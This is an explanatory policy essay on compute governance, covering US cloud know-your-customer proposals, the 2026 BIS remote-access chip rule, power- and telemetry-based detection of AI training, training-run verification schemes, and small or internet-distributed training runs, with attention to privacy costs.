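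Many of the 2021 commenters supported record-keeping across a wide range of services, and many wanted American investigators to regain access to information about who owns website names, which European privacy law had made harder to get. Supporters of the proposal could also point out that hackers often steal private information. An identity rule that prevented a few large thefts of health records could protect more privacy than it took away. But the department couldn't put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, and it offered no evidence about how many attacks identity checks would prevent.

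### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim designed their 2023 proposal for AI, so they wanted cloud providers to identify only customers who buy very large amounts of AI computing. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues had this kind of check in mind when they wrote that there would be almost no privacy burden on consumers.

The two designs would treat a small customer very differently. Suppose a doctoral student in Kuala Lumpur opens an account with an American cloud company and rents eight H100s for a day to fine-tune a language model. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would do about 2 × 10^20 FLOP that day, so she would have to repeat the job almost 500,000 times to reach 10^26 FLOP.

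Under the identity part of the 2024 proposal, a customer would have to give a cloud company six kinds of data before it opened her account. The company would verify her identity, perhaps with her passport, log the time and IP address of each visit, and keep the records for at least two years after she left. The same rules would apply if she rented a single ordinary server to host her website. Under the AI part, the company would report nothing about her if she had not trained a large enough model.

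Under Egan and Heim's design, she would face no new check. The company would have her email address and card number, as it would without any law. A small difference in drafting therefore determines whether "know your customer" rules cover a few dozen companies or a large share of internet users.

A company could hide a large training run from a rule with a high threshold by dividing it among many accounts or renting from several providers. A provider can see how much each account uses from its own bills, but it has to know something about the account holders to discover that 50 small accounts belong to one customer. Regulators who worry about splitting will be tempted to lower the threshold, but they could instead look only at groups of accounts that share a payment card or exchange a lot of data, which would leave most small customers alone.

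A threshold of this kind would also be nearly useless against hackers who rent one server. Egan and Heim's scheme is more private largely because it has a narrower purpose.

### After the AI order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The Commerce Department had not finalized the 2024 proposal by then, so no provider had ever been required to report a customer's training run to the department. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to require those reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers.

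It did not revoke Executive Order 13984, the order on hackers, so the part of the proposal with no compute threshold, which covered proxies and ordinary servers, kept most of its legal basis. The part limited to large AI models lost its legal basis.

The government then approached cloud computing through export controls. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license advanced chips worldwide. At the same time it warned about supplying chips to cloud providers that trained models for companies headquartered in China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS treated this as a red flag that the chips might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter who heeded the warning would want to know who the cloud provider's customers were and something about their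 models.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register put a similar duty on some buyers inside China. To obtain a licence for certain chips, an exporter had to show that the final recipient would use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote use by prohibited parties. A Chinese cloud company that wanted the chips would therefore have to check its customers to meet an American licensing requirement.

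### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on 19 November. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

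The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country in the United States' "Country Group D:5". That group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,840:

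12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

That agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Renting 758 of them at $5.60 an hour would cost about $3 million a month, so no ordinary person will pass the limit. The limit is still much lower than the thresholds for training. At 30 per cent of their peak, these chips would need about 17 months to do 10^25 FLOP and 14 years to do 10^26. TPP measures how fast the chips can work, while a training threshold measures how much work they have done. A limit on speed is easier to apply in advance, since nobody has to know how long the customer will use the chips or what for.

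According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, and to access through an intermediary. BIS can also require a licence in other cases by informing a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk. If a data centre later starts providing this much computing to a covered company, it needs permission for chips it already has. The Vanguard USA reports that operators that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

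### Whose details the new rule requires

The 12-million limit decides when somebody needs a licence, but not whose background a data centre has to check. An operator has to know which of its customers are covered companies before it can work out how much computing it provides to them, which brings back the 2024 proposal's problem of finding out who is foreign.

BIS tells data centres and exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries. These checks could collect personal data about people who have never rented a chip. For example, if the founder of a start-up in Singapore has an uncle in Shenzhen who owns a small stake in it, the data centre could record the uncle's name, even though his stake doesn't necessarily make the company Chinese under the rule.

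The doctoral student in Kuala Lumpur should fare better than under the 2024 proposal. Her eight chips are about 1 per cent of the limit, and she is renting them as a private individual. A cautious operator might still ask where she lives and whether she is acting for a company, because many small accounts could add up to a large one. Ticking a box might be enough. BIS could protect customers like her by stating that operators need not check anyone renting less than a certain amount unless there are signs that someone is splitting a large rental across accounts.

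Under the new rule, National Law Review reports, BIS also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead with the sale. A server maker in Texas could learn a good deal about the clients of a cloud company in Johor. Much of that information is a commercial secret, but a client's refusal to share it would count against the sale.

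The government routinely receives less. Officials see licence applications, and they can seek an exporter's records when they investigate. They also get reports under another part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if the party supplying the chips reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations. These country rules cover shipments of chips, so they mostly reveal which companies buy chips and where the chips go.

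Chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, don't need the new data-centre licence because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat to national security. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know that its customer is running a recommender system, as well as who the customer is. But the exemption also gives officials less reason to look at the personal information in these systems, provided they accept the operator's word for what the chips are doing.

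### The Remote Access Security Act

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to make this rule. The export statute it relies on covers sending goods, software and technology abroad, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expand its authority to cover this kind of access. WilmerHale infers from this support that the agency thought it needed a change in the law. BIS issued the rule while the bill was still a proposal.

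The bill mainly gives the department power to write rules later. Those rules would set how much computing triggers a check, what customers must answer and who sees the answers. Someone who supports closing the gap for Chinese companies could reasonably ask Congress to add a minimum amount of computing and a limit on record-keeping to the bill, since the 2024 proposal shows how far the department might go without them.

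### How texts differ from practice

American rules on AI chips have been a poor guide to what officials will do. The AI Diffusion Rule was law from January 2025 until November 2026, but BIS says it never enforced the rule. BIS had also banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China since October 2023, and many companies thought the ban did not cover rented computing. National Law Review reports that the agency now says it always did. A cloud company that had read the text and the published guidance carefully could still have been wrong about its duties.

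The November rule is too new to have a track record. Comments are open until January 2027, and BIS may change it. Its effect on privacy will depend on details that legal texts don't settle, such as how many questions nervous data centre operators ask their small customers and how often investigators request the answers. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If BIS has doubts about the rule, it might enforce it lightly, or it might leave companies to guess what is required, and they would then probably collect more than they need.

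## Technical tests: what can be learned about a workload without reading it

Identity checks show who rents chips, but not what the chips are doing. Under the November rule, a data centre can claim the exemption for recommender systems, and officials have little evidence beyond that claim that its chips run one. They could check by reading the customer's code and data, but that would expose private information, largely records of what people watched, clicked on and bought. Researchers have therefore tried to infer what a computer is doing from its bills, network traffic and electricity use.

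### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers hold much of this evidence already. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied providers' privacy policies, conducted six interviews with providers, and sorted the records into five groups:

1. Customer details, such as names, card numbers and IP addresses.
2. Billing records, which show the type and number of chips a customer rented and for how many hours.
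3. Readings for a whole cluster, such as its power use and the traffic between its machines. Providers collect these to keep the service running.
4. Readings for each machine, such as how busy its chips and memory are. Some providers collect these.
5. The customer's code, data and training settings, which providers normally don't inspect.

Most of the personal data is in the first and last groups, while the middle three are the most useful for working out what type of work is running. This suggests that monitoring chips may not require collecting much personal data.

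Billing records alone can show that most customers have not done a large training run. Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting. It works like the European Commission's hardware-based method. If the provider assumes that the chips always ran at peak speed, the result is an upper limit on any training run the customer could have done. Eight H100s running at peak speed for a year could do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider could therefore tell from the bill alone that the doctoral student in Kuala Lumpur had not reached the threshold. To reach it in 90 days, a customer would need about 1,300 H100s, even at constant peak speed.

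For the few customers who rent that many, the bill is not enough, because the same chips could train one large model, train twenty small ones or run a chatbot. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers then classify the work, in roughly five steps:

1. List the hardware configurations that are powerful enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. Collect cluster and machine readings from known jobs on each of them, and label each job by type.
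3. Use these examples to set simple limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into the same types.
4. Verify the identity of any customer who wants such hardware, and ask what they intend to run.
5. Compare the classifier's result with the customer's answer, and investigate if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

In 2024, some researchers expected a frontier training run to be fairly distinctive. It would keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, the chips would exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic would go to or from the internet.

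This procedure requires little data beyond what providers already collect, but it uses those records for a new purpose. A customer who accepts power readings for maintenance hasn't necessarily agreed to let a regulator use them as evidence. Heim and colleagues say that providers would have to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such data. They also concede that some machine-level readings could expose details of the customer's data. As with location checks, a follow-up investigation would be more intrusive than the test.

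### How well the tests work

The early research came from people who run large computers and wanted to manage them better. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022) describes the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from a cluster of 224 machines with two Nvidia graphics processors each. For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), researchers labelled AI training jobs by hand and invited others to build classifiers for them. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this dataset of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody had tried to disguise the jobs.

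That result is of limited use to a regulator, who mostly wants to know whether a customer is training a model at all, and leading developers now like to keep the design of their models secret. Heim and colleagues add that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

Tests in 2026 concentrated on recognising training, which differs physically from inference. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens because it includes a backward pass. The parameter update that follows is a short period of lower activity in which the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory.

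The tests took readings at increasing distances from the calculation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but looked for departures from permitted work instead of signs of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre.

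| Test | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work, on models left out of the classifier's training |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip running a small model | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training flagged, and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |
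| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings, five minutes at a time | At least 96% of undisguised training found, at a 1% false-alarm rate |

The researchers ran or simulated all the work in these tests themselves, without real customers. They therefore knew the right answers, but probably covered a narrower range of jobs than a commercial cloud company would see. The 98.2 per cent figure includes runs that Rahman and Tajdari had deliberately disguised. On undisguised work of a kind the classifier had not been trained on, the figure was 97.6 per cent. Disguise lowers accuracy, to below 50 per cent in the hardest cases, although the researchers recovered much of the loss by improving their tests.

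The tests were also small. The largest tests on real hardware used eight chips in one machine, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may well be easier to detect, because chips that train one model together must exchange data and stay synchronised, and Rahman and Tajdari detected training more reliably on several chips than on one. But the only evidence here for a whole data centre comes from a simulation, and according to that paper, other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

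According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and inference could become harder to tell apart as the two grow more alike. A developer who has a model write many answers and then trains it on the best ones spends much of the run on inference. A classifier might label most of that run correctly, minute by minute, and still give a regulator the wrong impression of the run as a whole.

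### False alarms and who has to explain them

A small error rate can still affect many innocent customers, because most jobs aren't undeclared training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the 30-second samples that contained no training. Suppose the same rate applied to whole jobs, and a provider checked 10,000 jobs of which 100 were undeclared training. The classifier would catch 99 of those and wrongly flag about 300 others, so about three in four customers asked to explain a flagged job would have done nothing wrong.

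Regulators can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of simulated readings, they could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and still catch most training runs. At that rate, the provider in the example would question about ten innocent customers instead of 300. The warning would come later, but the delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts three months.

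Kimpson's method does not need examples of forbidden work. An inspector records the chip's current during every task the operator has declared, and a program later raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared scientific and other non-AI calculations, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. Leaving a permitted task out of the recordings had a similar effect, and a faulty set of recordings could also make the program miss training without any warning. The low false-alarm count is less impressive than it looks, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. During active inference, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as six an hour.

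This method would suit a site with one operator that has agreed, perhaps under a treaty, to run only a few tasks. In a public cloud, every customer would have to declare every kind of work in advance, so the provider would learn much more than it would from a classifier that only detects training.

It also matters who takes the readings. A cloud provider can use the chips' built-in readings to check on its customers, because customers don't control the underlying machines. A provider under suspicion could forge those readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say their results would in that case depend on tamper-resistant hardware that engineers still have to build. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores whether the time a chip takes over calculations and memory access could reveal how heavily it is in use when nobody can trust its readings. Readings from an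 inspector's own current probe are harder to fake, but somebody has to install the probe next to the chip and probably stay to guard it. A meter on the building's power supply is much less intrusive. In the simulation it needed only two readings a second, and it would measure the combined power use of everyone in the building.

### What the signals reveal about people

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they don't include the model's weights, its training data or the developer's settings. The readings do seem to protect ordinary people's privacy, since a chip's temperature, taken once a second, won't reveal what a patient told a chatbot.

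More detailed signals are less safe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. Some language models pass each token to a few of their many internal parts, called experts. In other studies, researchers reconstructed much of what users wrote from records of which experts handled each token. Kulp co-authored one of those studies.

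None of the 2026 tests tried to recover text, and a chip's total current is a much cruder signal than a list of experts. But Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second, and a regulator who kept such recordings would be relying on nobody finding a better way to analyse them. Their classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 samples a second, 256 times fewer, so a rule could require inspectors to use the slowest probe that works and to delete each recording after classifying it.

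Collecting more detail can also slow the workload. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a system that identifies types of inference with a chip-debugging tool, slows the work by 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. They measured no slowdown from taking their own readings.

Commercial secrets are much harder to protect than people's conversations, because the test is meant to reveal some of them. A provider that can recognise training can tell when a developer started training its next model and how long the run lasted. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or have close ties to a company that does, so the provider may be a competitor.

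This harm is real, but it differs in kind from a leak of users' conversations. A developer can negotiate over the usage records it knows the provider holds, and can sue if they leak. A chatbot user whose conversation leaks through a recording of electric current would probably never find out. Safeguards such as letting only a regulator see the results would help the developer, but the user's privacy depends on nobody making a detailed recording.

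### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A regulator can use a classifier to detect that a chip is training a model, but not to determine whether the law allows that model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two may differ only in code and data. Enforcing a rule about the contents of training, such as a ban on using code written for cyberattacks, therefore requires more than a classifier.

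Shavit designed one that would keep the developer's data secret. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps the copy. The chip records only a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the copy but that doesn't reveal what is in it.
2. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the settings, the training data in the order the program used them, and saved versions of the model along the way.
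3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a transcript.
5. To test whether a transcript is genuine, the inspectors choose some segments at random. For each one, a computer starts from one saved version, repeats the training on the listed data, and checks that the result is very close to the next saved version. It won't be identical, because tiny hardware differences add up.
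6. If the transcript passes, a program checks it against the rules.

Random checks can work well even if they cover only a small part of a run. Suppose that 1 per cent of the segments in a transcript are false. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true one, so the probability that 300 checks find at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed for this result hardly depends on the length of the run. If the transcript has 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 0.3 per cent of the original computing. But the number needed depends heavily on how much of the transcript is false. If only 0.1 per cent is false, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding any of it, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

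The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a false segment, which Shavit doesn't claim. Other researchers had already forged records that passed earlier versions of the test, and he describes a reliable version as an open problem. If a check detected false segments only half the time, the 95 per cent figure would fall to 78 per cent.

Inspectors would also have to examine enough chips, and a high threshold makes this much less intrusive. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For a developer with 100,000 chips, they would have to examine about 60 if the run takes 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 770 if it takes 10^25, and more than 24,000 if it takes about 3 × 10^23, the amount used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020.

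Without an exemption, the scheme would still create paperwork for small users, even though the rule is about very large models. A fingerprint doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one. Shavit notes that the owner would therefore need a transcript for every training run on the chips that inspectors picked, not just the largest. If a cloud company's chips were under inspection, the doctoral student might have to keep a full record of her fine-tuning run in case inspectors picked one of her eight chips. Shavit would like to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research, and a provider could set aside a group of machines for small customers.

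### Getting an answer without handing over the data

Repeating a segment of training requires the original data, which may be personal. A hospital group might train a model on patients' notes, or a chatbot company on its users' conversations. The developer would also have to keep the data until the inspection was over, even if a patient asked for their notes to be deleted.

Shavit's remedy is to run the checks on a small cluster that both the developer and the inspectors trust. The cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The developer loads the transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the fingerprints, repeats the chosen segments, and outputs only "passed" or "failed". A neutral organisation could run the cluster, or the two sides could supervise it together. It might even be in the developer's building, so that the data never left the site, as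 long as inspectors could examine the machines.

This method protects people well if inspectors ask only a few general questions. A "yes" to "does this training run comply with the rule?" reveals almost nothing about any patient. But the answers to 33 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one person among eight billion, so an inspector who could run any program on the data might gradually learn a lot about somebody. A law that relies on this method should therefore list the permitted questions in advance.

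Two other methods might give the same kind of answer without a separate cluster. Confidential computing uses a protected area of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data hidden even from the company that owns the machine. The chip can sign a statement about what ran there. The other method is a cryptographic proof, a file that the developer computes from the data and that lets anyone check that a calculation was correct without revealing the data.

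| Method | What a cloud provider can see | What the regulator receives | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster | Nothing of the check itself | "Passed" or "failed" | The cluster and the people guarding it |
| Confidential computing | Chip-hours, power and traffic, but not code or data | A signed answer | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | Whatever it sees of any other job | An answer and a proof | Mathematics, and that the proof covers the real run |

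Confidential computing is the closer of the two to practical use. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel already have a protected area, and cloud companies increasingly offer this feature to customers who want to keep their work private from the provider. In principle, developers could use it to show that they had run a required safety test or had not trained on a forbidden dataset. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could also measure how much computing they do inside such an area, so that the owner couldn't alter the total.

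In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques for proving compliance in commercial use. They thought checks on training were less well explored than checks on finished models, and they wanted developers to make sure the techniques didn't noticeably slow the work down. More ambitious designs, in which the hardware itself would prove that a chip had not done certain things, were still at an early stage in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A regulator writing rules today could reasonably ask for a pilot scheme, but shouldn't make the rules depend on it.

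Cryptographic proofs would be better for privacy, since they don't require anyone to trust a chip maker or a guarded room, but they take a lot of computing. In 2023 Shavit judged them far too inefficient for long stretches of training on models with billions of parameters. He would use them only for small supporting claims, such as how far apart two saved versions of a model are. The expense matters because developers have to accept the scheme, and Shavit thought they would comply much more readily if verification added 1 per cent to the cost of training than if it added 20.

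Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the developer chose to present. It can't show that the developer has no other chips, so Shavit's scheme also needs a directory of who owns each AI chip. He would leave out individual owners as long as they held only a small fraction of the total.

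## Training demonstrations: small, specialised and distributed training

Compute rules protect most people's privacy by exempting small users. How safe that exemption is depends on what small users can train. Developers have trained a wide range of models below the legal thresholds, some on home computers. These models provide evidence of what the rules miss and who would be affected if governments narrowed the exemption.

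### Small and specialised models

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, which is under a hundredth of the EU's threshold. At $5.60 an hour for an H100, that much compute would cost at most about $520,000. AlphaFold 2 still far outperformed earlier programs on a problem that biologists had worked on for decades. A specialised model can be this cheap to train because it learns one subject rather than the many a chatbot has to cover.

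AlphaFold 2 is a useful scientific tool, but a harmful biological model might need no more computing than it did. The 2023 executive order accounted for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, though AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that. A threshold for one subject affects far fewer people than a general one, but applying it requires knowing what data the model is trained on, which is the deepest of the six levels of information.

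General-purpose models below the thresholds are also becoming large. In August 2026 Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion on each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gives a plan of 18 trillion tokens over about three months. Counting only the parameters in use, the total is:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

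That is a quarter of the EU's threshold and would cost about $13 million at the same price. Marin publishes its design, data and progress as it goes along, so a regulator would learn almost nothing new from requiring it to report the run.

### Building on a finished model

Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used slightly more, 1.3 per cent, to turn a 72-billion-parameter model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Much smaller jobs are common. In an industry speed test in June 2026, Nvidia fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in 0.4 minutes on 512 of its newest chips, or about 3.4 chip-hours. By 2023, researchers had shown that people could change a released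 model's behaviour, including behaviour instilled by safety training, for a tiny fraction of what the model had cost to build.

The doctoral student in Kuala Lumpur used 2 × 10^20 FLOP in one day. Any threshold on training compute low enough to cover work this small would also cover ordinary users.

A distilled model's training total leaves out its parent's compute, which can be far larger. Suppose a parent took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens of the parent's output. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of the parent's total. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, points out that a student nearly as capable as its parent could fall below 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the EU's AI Act can still cover such a model, because the Act also lets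 officials judge a model's abilities by other means, such as benchmarks.

Distillation is a smaller problem for compute rules than its low compute use implies, because it needs a capable existing model to learn from. That model was probably trained in a large data centre with compute above the threshold, and a regulator can require its developer to control who uses it. The developer loses that control once it publishes the weights.

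Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, get much of their ability from further training on their own best attempts at problems. Most of this work is inference, to generate the attempts. The machines that do it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model.

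Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say the cause may be this kind of training in general. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3.

### How distributed training works

Chips that train one model together normally exchange updates after every step. Data centres connect them with very fast links, but a home internet connection may upload only about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days at that speed. Training would require roughly 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

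DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and receives a different share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which shows how its training has changed the model.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. They apply the average to the shared model, and everyone starts the next round from the result.

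If there are M sites, the old weights are θ, and site m finishes the round with θ_m, the average change is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

Subtracting Δ from θ would give the plain average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, because this produces a better model.

Sites that exchange data every 500 training steps instead of every step send 500 times less data, and the model is only slightly worse. The model gets worse as sites are added, because each site's copy drifts in its own direction. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Extrapolating from this pattern, Epoch AI roughly estimates that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computing as training at one site.

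Developers can also shrink what the sites send. In Lidin and colleagues' method, each site picks the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounds them to two bits each, and saves the remainder for later rounds. This makes each message more than 146 times smaller. The sites exchange messages only once every 30 steps, so they send over 4,000 times less data than if they exchanged everything at every step.

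Large companies want these methods too, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for their biggest runs. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. In 2026 Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다*. Google's method lets each site keep training when another fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated failures among 2.4 million chips. When all the chips had to stay synchronised, they did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when the system could drop broken ones. Dividing them into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 per cent.

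This use of distributed training hardly affects the privacy argument. The run occupies more buildings, but one company still owns or rents them all, so a rule on the run still applies only to that company. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI also expects developers to build much larger single sites before they spread their runs across a dozen. Training over the internet on machines that belong to many different people affects the privacy argument more.

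### Training over the internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was one of the first sizeable models trained across separate sites. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06 per cent of 10^26. Up to 14 sites, each with eight H100s, took part at once. They alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of exchanging updates.

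Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is eight times INTELLECT-1's total, but only 5 per cent of the EU's threshold and 0.5 per cent of 10^26. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind. They may be right, although Epoch AI's range for the biggest earlier runs extends to 6 × 10^23. At least 70 participants contributed, with no more than 20 counting towards any one update. After every 20 minutes of training, the sites took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the slow connections wasted little time.

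Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but the organisers expected participants to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Few people have that hardware at home, and Pluralis-8B was much closer to a volunteer project. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each participant held only one part of the model, so a card with little memory could still be useful. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as a conventional cluster of H100s. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller project that trained a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate professional graphics cards.

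In 2024 Sastry and colleagues considered training on scattered gaming machines technically infeasible. Pluralis-8B shows that it is now feasible for small models, but its training used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the same rate per machine, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 40 days would take about 128,000 machines, and reaching 10^26 would take about 1.3 million, even if adding machines did not reduce efficiency.

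The largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Epoch AI also found that the scale of internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. However, growth appears to have slowed. The eightfold increase to Covenant-72B took about 15 months, which is roughly fivefold a year and no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they suggest that early growth was fast because the first projects were tiny.

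Epoch AI also considered how much computing power such a network could gather. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which would pass the EU's threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI, which is a very different kind of work. In Epoch AI's most optimistic comparison, the $30 billion spent on Bitcoin equipment would have paid for a frontier-sized training run if it had been spent on AI chips instead. Epoch AI still thinks training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because it doesn't expect anyone to assemble enough computing power.

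### How fast requirements fall

A fixed threshold misses more over time even if small developers never get more computing, because they learn to do more with what they have. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and developers become g times as efficient each year. The time until the same ability takes a tenth as much is:

years = log 10 ÷ log g

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it takes 10^25 FLOP | Years until it takes 10^24 FLOP |
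|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |

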